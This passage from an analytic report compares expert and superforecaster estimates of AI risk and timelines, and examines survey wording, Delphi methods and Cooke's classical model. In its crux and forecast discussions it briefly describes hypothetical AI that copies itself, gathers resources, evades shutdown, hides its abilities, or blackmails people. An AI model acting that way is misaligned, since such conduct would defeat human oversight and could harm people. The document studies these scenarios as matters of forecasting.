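D measures how much better a forecaster expects to score by reporting the new estimate q instead of the old estimate p. In the example, using natural logarithms, D is 0.223 if AI fails the test and 0.037 if it doesn't, so the value of information is 0.083. A perfect crux, which would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen, would score 0.500, so the safety test is worth 17% of the maximum.

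The percentage of the maximum is a fairer way to compare the two groups than the raw scale, because people who are almost certain have little left to learn. On the raw scale, moving from 15% to 18% counts for nearly nine times as much as moving from 0.1% to 0.2%. As a percentage of the maximum, moving from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for about six times as much as moving from 15% to 18%.

None of the real questions about events by 2030 was worth close to 17% to the typical participant. The best was worth 2.4% of the maximum to the median concerned participant, and the best for the skeptics was worth 1.2%. The medians rise to 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the skeptics if we take each person's own best question, because participants differed about which questions mattered.

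### The best cruxes and what they would change

The table shows median answers to some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row need not be consistent with each other, as one person's answers would have to be.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
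| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| The superforecasters' median estimate of AI risk reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

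Each group's most valuable question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The typical skeptic would not change their view at all if the alignment researchers changed theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw such a change as a sign of new evidence rather than as a reason in itself. Even so, ideal reasoners converge only if they trust each other's reasoning, and these two groups mostly didn't.

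Several popular questions had no informational value for the median member of either group, including whether American economic growth would average 4% a year and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment.

The question about copying, resources and shutdown had the most potential to bring the two sides closer. It refers to findings by METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation. Of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, 49 would expect this question to reduce their disagreement more than any other.

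Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a middling pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 pp. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, the gap widens to about 30 pp, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake's forecast barely changes. If they don't, it shrinks to 19.2 pp. The researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, and concluded that answering the question would, on average, close 5.35% of the gap, or about 1.2 pp.

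That percentage comes from their logarithmic measure of disagreement. A plain weighted average of the two possible gaps is 21.7 pp, which makes the expected reduction about 1.0 pp. The reduction also depends on whose forecast we use. If we use Yael's 31.5% chance of a positive finding, the expected gap stays at 22.7 pp, since Yael can't expect to become less worried on average. If we use Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9 pp. The convergence they expect therefore comes from giving some weight to Blake's view that the abilities probably won't appear.

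A low estimate also limits how likely any crux is to raise it substantially. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher. The institute may have missed better questions, though. In a separate project, it interviewed experts to find informative questions about AI, and eight superforecasters' answers suggested that these questions were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting websites.

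Most of the cruxes have until 2030 to resolve, but the one about mathematics can already be judged. The question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and a proof produced with AI arrived in November 2026. Under the question's rules, a panel must still decide whether AI supplied the key pieces. The skeptics had given a positive resolution twice the probability that the concerned group had. By the participants' own answers, however, that result should hardly affect their estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

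The question about copying, resources and shutdown stays open until the end of 2030. METR's review of the risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was based mainly on the models' limited capabilities, so a positive finding about them is unlikely.

### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider set of harms over a longer period. The harms were extinction caused by AI or its misuse, a fall in the human population to less than half its 2023 level, and average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

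| Period in which AI causes at least one of these harms | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The medians in the last row imply a 40% chance of serious harm for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, stresses in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period. The match between the groups is rough, however, because the skeptics' four medians add up to about 110%, and adding their three dated figures would give almost 40% instead of 30%. Also, nobody has a track record of forecasting over a thousand years.

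For this century, the concerned group's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe was about 170 times the skeptics', but its estimate for the wider set of harms was less than five times theirs. The skeptics were more worried about some of these harms. They gave a 4% chance that people would use AI to make life miserable for most of humanity by 2100, for example through a surveillance state, while the concerned group gave 2%.

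The groups disagreed most about the probability that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, which the concerned group put at 12% and the skeptics at about 0.02%. They also disagreed about whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, with medians of 32% and 1%, so the dispute was not only about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

### The pace of change and the burden of proof

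Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the skeptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics said it would never happen.

The skeptics expected a long delay because they thought the last few tasks might be the hardest to automate, robots might improve more slowly than software, and companies and governments would take time to adopt new technology. They also gave a 20% chance that society would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Concerned participants replied that AI as capable as a person would speed up AI research and could act without robots, through computer systems or by paying or blackmailing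 people.

The two groups also disagreed about what goals such an AI would have. The concerned group argued that a system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, and that people might be obstacles. The skeptics accepted that this was possible but saw no reason to think dangerous goals were more likely than the many harmless ones. They wanted to see the behaviour in real systems before giving the argument much weight.

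Behind this was a disagreement about which side had the burden of proof. Skeptics tended to list the steps that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are four, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it, the risk is 6%. Concerned participants tended to list what would have to go right for humanity to survive. If there are also four of these, each with an 80% chance, the risk is 59%. Neither method is wrong in itself, and neither set of numbers looks extreme, but the answer depends heavily on which list a person starts with. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that both sides believed extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The two sides disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would end human history or that humans would survive alongside something more intelligent.

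This account comes from what participants wrote and said, and people may not know why they hold a view. The researchers leave open whether training, personality or social incentives also contributed to the disagreement.

### Objections to the wording

One reader of the results asked what it means for an AI to evade shutdown. It could mean renting servers from several companies so that a new copy starts whenever someone stops an old one, or breaking into secure private computing centres, which is much harder. The question's full text requires evidence from real or closely simulated conditions but leaves the evaluators to decide what counts as success, so participants may have had different meanings in mind when they gave their probabilities.

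Participants who pictured the same finding could react in opposite ways. Five concerned participants would have raised their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points. Another would have cut theirs from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous AI would hide such abilities, so one that displayed them was probably safe. Some skeptics suspected that safety organisations had an incentive to announce a positive result.

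In a separate comment on the results, a reader who put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at about five times that of extinction objected to the emphasis on extinction. The survey of wider harms partly addresses this, but an AI takeover that left people alive and fairly comfortable would not count as extinction or as one of the harms surveyed. One concerned participant lowered their estimate of catastrophe after giving more weight to takeovers that didn't kill everyone. The reader also found the question about AI displacing humans hard to interpret, because it could include people following the advice of loyal AI systems or gradually merging with machines. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that some participants didn't regard displacement as bad, and they list better definitions among the improvements they would like to make.

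The institute asked two of the questions twice, first allowing about ten minutes and later about an hour, as a rough test of how stable the answers were. One concerned a pair of AI disasters, the second worse than the first. The concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37% in the quick version and 17% in the longer one, where individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The other concerned the finding about copying, resources and shutdown, for which the group's median probability fell from 40% to 25%. These changes show that a crux's score can depend on how long people think about it, although this was not a clean retest because the wording changed slightly and the participants had talked in between.

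The scores are also reliable only if people can predict how they will react to news. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would barely change their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because of governments' growing attention to AI. The rankings were also uncertain. When the researchers repeatedly redrew their samples of eleven at random, most of the order among the skeptics' questions proved to be noise.

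### What this design can measure

Selecting people from the extremes makes the gap between groups as wide as possible. Suppose 100 experts have estimates spread evenly between 0% and 20%. The eleven highest and the eleven lowest would differ by about 18 percentage points on average, while two random groups of eleven would typically differ by about 2.5 points. The gap between 0.12% and 20% therefore doesn't measure how far apart two ordinary panels of AI experts would be.

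The design is better suited to testing whether sharing information removes a disagreement. People chosen for extreme answers often give less extreme ones when asked again, which would have narrowed the gap even if nobody had been persuaded. This makes it more striking that the gap narrowed so little. However, the study involved only one group of 22 people, and the skeptics were given extra reading and talks. It also had no comparison group that followed the news without joining the discussions, so nobody can say how much the discussions themselves changed people's answers.

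The institute could address part of this by recruiting people from both camps again and dividing each camp at random between two mixed groups that have no contact. If both groups identified the same cruxes and kept a similar gap between the camps, the causes of the disagreement would seem to lie in the camps themselves. If one group converged and the other didn't, the explanation would have to include which people were in each group.

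## Surveys and large Delphi studies of AI risk and timelines

The adversarial collaboration had 22 participants and the tournament had about 30 AI experts, while surveys can reach thousands. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 10 pp, the average of eleven people has a standard error of 3 pp, compared with 0.2 pp for 2,778 people, the size of the largest survey covered here. Respondents also answer alone, so no discussion pulls a whole sample in one direction. When two large surveys clearly disagree, the difference probably comes from whom the organisers asked, when they asked, or how they worded the question, rather than from chance.

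A large sample does not correct for people who decline to answer. Response rates of around a fifth are common in this field. If a fifth of researchers reply and put some risk at 5% on average, while the rest would have said 2%, the average for the whole field is 2.6%. The survey average will still be about 5%, however many people the organisers contact.

### Four groups and one questionnaire

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025; first published in 2014) reports how four groups answered the same questionnaire in 2012 and 2013. Two groups came from conferences, one on the philosophy and theory of AI and one on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The others were members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions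 at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines, gives the medians in its summary, *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*.

| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited authors | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

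The groups were within ten years of each other on the 50% date, but 28 years apart on the 90% date. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) suggests that AGI researchers might be predisposed to expect early success, yet their 50% date was the same as the most-cited authors'. This match is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because people tend to name round years. The samples were also small and uneven. Only 29 of the 170 respondents came from the most-cited list, and response rates ranged from 10% in the Greek association to 65% in the AGI group. Because different pools answered the same questionnaire, the survey compared populations rather than replicating a result.

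A later survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), found a clearer difference between groups. It questioned people at three AI conferences in 2018, and the conference a person attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast. People at the meeting on human-level AI expected faster progress and were less uncertain about it. Across all three conferences, the median respondent saw a 50% chance that AI would be able to automate 90% of current human tasks within 25 years, and 99% of them within 50 years.

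### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers in several rounds. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 round, in which 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted from two leading conferences replied. Most estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

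AI Impacts repeated both versions in 2022 and 2023, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports. The table shows the year by which each combined forecast reached a 50% probability.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Respondents expected full automation of occupations about 70 to 100 years after machines could do every task, although it should not come later, because every job is made up of tasks. Earlier questions may have contributed to this gap. In the 2023 survey, respondents asked about all occupations first estimated when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Someone who has just thought about how hard it would be to replace a surgeon may be more cautious than someone considering "tasks"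 in the abstract. Question order had a similar but much smaller effect in O'Hagan's training courses.

Newspaper readers are unlikely to learn that there were two versions. The PYMNTS headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* gives the earlier date, which comes from answers collected in 2023, but a headline giving 2116 would have been equally accurate.

The very late dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent supplies three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fit a curve through the three points and combine everyone's curves, and both steps require judgment. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 20% within 50. Any date beyond 50 years is then an extrapolation that depends on the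 choice of curve. A lognormal curve fits these answers almost exactly and reaches 50% after about 270 years. An exponential curve that gives 4%, 9% and 20% at those times reaches 50% after 155 years.

Combining the curves can matter just as much, because the mean and the median of the same answers can be far apart.

### How much wording matters compared with who and when

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers from the same two conferences that AI Impacts had used in 2016. The survey helps to separate changes in people's views from changes in who answered. Newly contacted researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Researchers who had already answered in 2016 moved their date for high-level machine intelligence from 2062 (then 46 years away) to 2076 (57 years away).

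The new respondents gave about the same date as those in the 2016 survey, but for an easier milestone, since "human-level" meant almost all economically relevant tasks and the 2016 survey's "high-level" meant all of them. Timelines may therefore have lengthened. They then shortened, and the 2023 survey's date for AI that can do every task was 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's. ChatGPT's release between those two surveys is a likely reason, but AI Impacts also recruited from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two.

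| What differed | Example | Difference in the 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Four groups in 2012 and 2013 | 10 years |
| Year and sample | "Every task" in 2022 and 2023 | 13 years |
| Year, same people | 2016 respondents asked again in 2019 | 14 years |
| Wording | "Every task" and "every occupation" in 2023 | 69 years |

Two people from the same conference who see different wordings may differ more on timelines than people from quite different parts of the field who see the same wording. The wording comparison is also the least confounded of the four, because AI Impacts assigned the wordings to respondents at random.

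Surveys of similar researchers give median risk estimates of 2%, 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 10% when the question named human inability to control AI as the cause, even though that is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to the outcome. The more specific wording doubled the estimate, whereas the gap between AI experts and superforecasters in the tournament was eightfold. *Forecasting AI Progress* asked about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence in general, and reports a median of 2% for the chance that they would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

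### The 2026 Delphi study

Most surveys cover AI as a whole. The University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a Delphi study that divided the subject into 24 risks, from toxic content to misaligned AI. The study, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025. The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds.

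Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would continue as they were, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under the first assumption, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, including dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%) and weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). Under the second, both of these fell to 12%, and five risks stayed above 10%.

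"Catastrophic" outcomes here include more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, the worldwide collapse of democracy, and a total surveillance state. The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives the result for 18 risks at the top of the page and the thresholds further down, so a hurried reader might think "catastrophic" means only mass death.

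The threshold for deaths is much more severe than the financial one. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which makes a million deaths equivalent to over $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks already caused more damage than that each year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion is above the $10 billion limit for "severe" but too small for "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues accept that small changes to the scale could move some risks across the 10% line.

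Chance could also move some risks across the threshold. False information averaged 12.8%, with a 95% interval of 8.9% to 18.1%. The five risks with the highest average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so a second panel could easily rank them in a different order.

Adding up the risks is also wrong. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If all 18 labels described aspects of the same disaster, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn against inferring a high one because the catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

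Recruitment may have raised the estimates. The team invited 826 people, directly or at a colleague's suggestion, and 163 of them took part. Others volunteered through a public form. The experts also rated the risks they worked on, which raises the same selection problem as in the tournament. The results differed somewhat on a separate question, which let everyone pick their three greatest concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on that question but twentieth by severity.

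### What a split-half test can find

The averages are more precise than those of a small panel, but the individual experts disagreed widely. 120 experts claimed knowledge of dangerous capabilities. If they all rated that risk, the published interval implies that their individual probabilities had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. The averages of two panels of ten drawn at random from the same pool would then typically differ by 12 percentage points just because their members were different.

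The data are public, so other researchers can test this directly by randomly splitting the people who rated a risk into two halves, comparing the averages, and repeating the process thousands of times. With 60 people in each half, the typical gap for dangerous capabilities should be about 5 percentage points. Environmental harm had only 34 raters in total, so the typical gap would be 9 percentage points if their ratings were equally spread out.

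Researchers could also check whether the two halves rank the 24 risks alike, by correlating the halves' averages across the risks. Each half is only half the size of the full panel, so its averages are noisier. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the correlation r′ that two full-sized samples would have from the correlation r between the halves:

r′ = 2r / (1 + r)

If the halves correlated at 0.5, full-sized samples would correlate at about 0.67.

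None of this would show what an independent Delphi panel would have said. Both halves saw the same histograms and comments, including each other's, before giving their final answers. For severity, the experts also saw an AI-generated summary above the comments. According to one summary, "skepticism dominates" about pragmatic measures against misaligned AI. If such a summary moved everyone's estimates, the gap between the halves would not show it.

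The split-half gap therefore contains only individual deviations, while the gap between two separate panels would also include their panel effects. With panel effects of 10 pp and the spread estimated above, two panels of 60 would typically differ by 15 pp, three times the split-half gap.

A fairer test would be to split the answers experts gave before they saw any feedback, although this would measure only the effect of who took part. To create parallel panels, organisers would have to divide the experts before feedback began and show each half only its own results. This would add little to the cost of an online survey.

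Saeri and colleagues report final estimates rather than a comparison of rounds, so the size of the change between rounds would also have to be calculated from the public data. A small change would be hard to interpret, because the survey pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which made keeping an answer easier than changing it.

Saeri and colleagues also pool the experts instead of comparing regions or disciplines, and the sample would support only a rough comparison. Among those who gave a region, 91 worked in North America, 76 in Europe and 17 in Asia. If experts in every region were equally likely to rate dangerous capabilities, about 40 in North America, 33 in Europe and seven or eight in Asia did so. The North American and European averages would have to differ by around 12 percentage points to stand out from chance, and the Asian group would be too small for a useful comparison.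 Disciplines would also be hard to compare, because many experts claimed knowledge of several risks.

### One panel over time

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now asks AI experts, superforecasters and the American public the same questions in a series of surveys. The first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), finds that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty, and a median doesn't show either.

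Two waves from 2026 allow a direct comparison of the groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provides the timeline forecasts, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) provides the forecast of a harmful event.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
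| AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

Experts' and superforecasters' answers were much closer to each other than to the public's. Superforecasters thought the harmful event was more likely than experts did, and they expected the software milestone sooner. In the tournament, they had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at a thirty-fifth of the experts' figure. But the two events are hardly comparable, because the catastrophe would have killed more than 10% of humanity and the harmful event would kill 50 people. The two groups could therefore agree about accidents and cyberattacks and still disagree about extinction.

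The institute also asked panelists the same question twice, nine months apart, in summer 2025 and spring 2026. They predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade and level 8 is a technology of the century. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the two groups fell by about half. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

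Individual answers were less stable than the averages. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered it by that much. These changes largely cancelled out, and some may reflect new information.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers a June and July 2026 survey wave on the benefits of AI. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought American chatbot users would want about $450 to give up AI for a month. Most groups expected life satisfaction to stay nearly flat even if AI progressed rapidly.

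Answers to some of the panel's questions are easy to misreport. One question asked what percentage of panelists would describe AI progress by 2030 as "rapid". The average expert answered 23%, and the institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. An answer of 23% could come from someone who sees a 23% chance that every panelist will choose "rapid", or from someone who is certain that 23% of them will. The institute changed its wording after readers objected.

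The AGI question has a similar complication. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happened. Multiplying the two answers gives a 40% chance by 2050 and, using the experts' later dates, 60% by 2065, so the overall 50% date is in the late 2050s rather than 2050. The definition also leaves out physical work, so neither date is directly comparable to the 2047 from AI Impacts, which covers every task.

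### Why the estimates do not line up

The table shows how much the questions about harm differ.

| Source | What has to happen | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | One event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
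| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people in five years | 2030 | 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid (medians) |
| Hadshar | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people in five years | 2030 | 0.35% (median) |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | An extremely bad long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence | No date | 2% (median) |

The first two rows share a financial threshold, but their definitions of harm differ, so they can be compared only roughly. The institute's experts also gave a one-in-four chance that the harmful event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% chance of the event happening at all gives about 16%. This is less than the Delphi panel's figure for a single risk over a slightly shorter period, even though the Delphi threshold for deaths is 20,000 times higher. The Delphi experts may have been more worried, but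 the gap may also reflect their definition, which included surveillance and the collapse of democracy and allowed losses to build up gradually instead of coming from one event.

The table also mixes means and medians. The Delphi study reports means because its experts supplied whole distributions, and a few very worried experts can pull a mean up. The other figures are medians.

The two rows about the deaths of more than 10% of people match much more closely. The tournament's 0.35% falls between the later panel's figures for slow and rapid progress, which looks like agreement between separate groups of experts. However, the tournament's experts were forecasting about eight years ahead to 2030, while the later panel was forecasting about four. If the risk were constant from year to year, the same probability would imply about twice the annual risk in the later survey.

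The difference in horizon hardly matters for 2100, but the answers are further apart. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% overall, while the later panel's experts gave 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. AI experts may have become less worried, or the institute may have recruited less worried ones. Its later panel includes economists and industry leaders, whereas many of the tournament's experts already worked on existential risk.

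Organisers could make comparisons between studies much easier by copying one question word for word from an earlier study, with the same definition, date and answer format, and publishing both the mean and the median. A gap on that question would show how far the two groups themselves differed, and would help readers interpret the gaps on the other questions.

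## Testing panels on questions with known answers

When two panels disagree about a risk that nobody can measure, an organiser can check which of them does better on questions with known answers. Cooke's classical model provides a procedure for this. Analysts normally use it to weight the members of a panel, but they can compare panels by scoring each panel's combined answer as if it came from one person. The comparison helps only if skill on the test questions carries over to judging the disputed risk.

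### How the classical model scores experts

*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes the steps. The analyst first collects test questions from the experts' field. Each answer is a quantity, such as the number of *Salmonella* infections in a Dutch province according to a confidential report. The experts shouldn't know the answer, but they should be able to give a sensible range.

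For every question, each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. Someone who answers 100, 150 and 300 sees a 5% chance that the true value is below 100, a 45% chance that it lies between 100 and 150, a 45% chance that it lies between 150 and 300, and a 5% chance that it is higher still. The analyst counts how many true values fell into each of the four intervals and calculates

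R = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

where M is the number of questions and s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true values in the four intervals. R is zero when the shares match the stated probabilities exactly. The statistical accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get an R at least this large by bad luck. Analysts approximate it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

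An expert could get a respectable accuracy score by giving enormous ranges, so the analyst also calculates an information score. For each question, this is

f₁ ln(f₁/r₁) + f₂ ln(f₂/r₂) + f₃ ln(f₃/r₃) + f₄ ln(f₄/r₄)

where the f values are the probabilities 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, and each r is the interval's share of the whole range of plausible values. For a percentage, a median of 50 with a range from 30 to 70 scores 0.55, and halving the range to 40 to 60 raises the score to 1.15. If a quantity has no natural limits, the analyst takes the plausible range from the panel's own lowest and highest answers, so an expert's score can change when a colleague joins or leaves.

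Each expert's weight is proportional to accuracy multiplied by information. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight, and analysts usually choose the cut-off that gives the combined answer the best score.

### Three experts and ten questions

Suppose three experts answer ten test questions. The table shows where the true values fell.

| | Below 5th percentile | 5th percentile to median | Median to 95th percentile | Above 95th percentile | Accuracy | Information | Weight |
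|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 86.4% |
| Expert B | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.06 | 1.15 | 13.2% |
| Expert C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.4% |

Expert A has the highest accuracy score possible with ten questions. Three true values fell above Expert B's range. If one of them had fallen below it instead, B's accuracy score would have been 0.31. A cut-off of 0.05 would remove Expert C.

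Concentrating the weight on Expert A would make the combined answer vary more from one panel to the next. If the three experts' answers to the real question are independent and equally variable, a plain average has a third of one expert's variance, while the weighted average has about three quarters of it. This loss of reproducibility is worth accepting only if Expert A is also likely to be closer to the truth on the real question.

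Ten questions also give rather crude scores. In an example from Hanea and Nane, two experts give identical 90% ranges, but four of the first expert's medians are exactly right. The first expert scores 0.39 and the second 0.83, because the formula counts a value equal to the median as below it. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into that difference, yet it would roughly double the second expert's weight. They recommend at least 15 test questions for a workshop of a day or more.

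Combined answers are usually much more accurate than individual ones, as in the WHO's study of food-borne disease. Of 322 experts in studies before 2006, 73% had an accuracy score below 0.05. Hanea and Nane combined the experts' answers in 74 studies in three ways, including equal weighting. Only 6.7% of the combined answers scored below 0.05.

### Do the weights help on new questions?

These studies belong to a database that researchers at Delft University of Technology built from past elicitations. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies from between 2006 and 2015. That comparison favored performance weights because it used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them.

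Robert Clemen argued that the weights should be tested on questions that had not been used to set them. He removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights, and checked the new combined estimate against the answer to the removed question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he examined. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng later extended the test and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40.

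Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. In their example, one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of heads, another says 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined forecast of a tail falls to 32%. The analyst then scores that forecast against the removed tail. Removing a head likewise lowers the forecast of a head to 32%. Over ten tosses, the combined forecast looks about a hundred times less likely to be right than it should. The example shows that Clemen's test was too harsh on performance weights, but not that they would pass a fairer test.

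Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights and the remaining 20% to score the result, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights scored higher in 42. Luck alone is very unlikely to explain either result.

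These tests ranked methods by the product of their accuracy and information scores. Equal weights were slightly more accurate in the 49 studies, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights, but performance weights won overall because they gave narrower ranges. An organiser who is mainly worried about overconfidence could choose equal weights based on the same evidence.

For best guesses, how analysts combine the answers matters more than how they weight the experts. The usual shortcut, averaging the experts' medians, had a typical error 1.46 times that of combining their whole distributions with equal weights and then taking the median. Switching from equal to performance weights reduced the error by only another 12% or so, even when tested on the same questions used to set the weights.

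The weights can also change greatly with the choice of test questions. The ice-sheet elicitation published in 2019 had 20 experts and 16 test questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of those questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them received all the weight with some sets of questions and none with others. A second organiser who recruited the same experts and got identical answers could therefore publish a different forecast by choosing different test questions. Cooke and colleagues accept that their results support the method in general and not any particular set of weights.

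### Skill or luck

In any group that takes a ten-question test, some people will score higher than others by luck. According to the random expert hypothesis, luck explains all the differences in experts' scores. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021), in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, tested this by scrambling panels. For each question, a computer randomly assigned the real answers to imaginary experts, so each imaginary expert's record mixed several people's answers. If the hypothesis is true, scores in real panels should be similar to scores in scrambled ones.

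Scrambling answers between experts can lower their average accuracy score, as experts A and C show. Their scores average 0.42. If scrambling divided their misses evenly, each imaginary expert would have two true values below the range, six inside it and two above, for a score of 0.10. The average would fall because both imaginary experts would have some of C's misses. When a real panel has a higher average than its scrambled versions, the good answers probably came from particular people.

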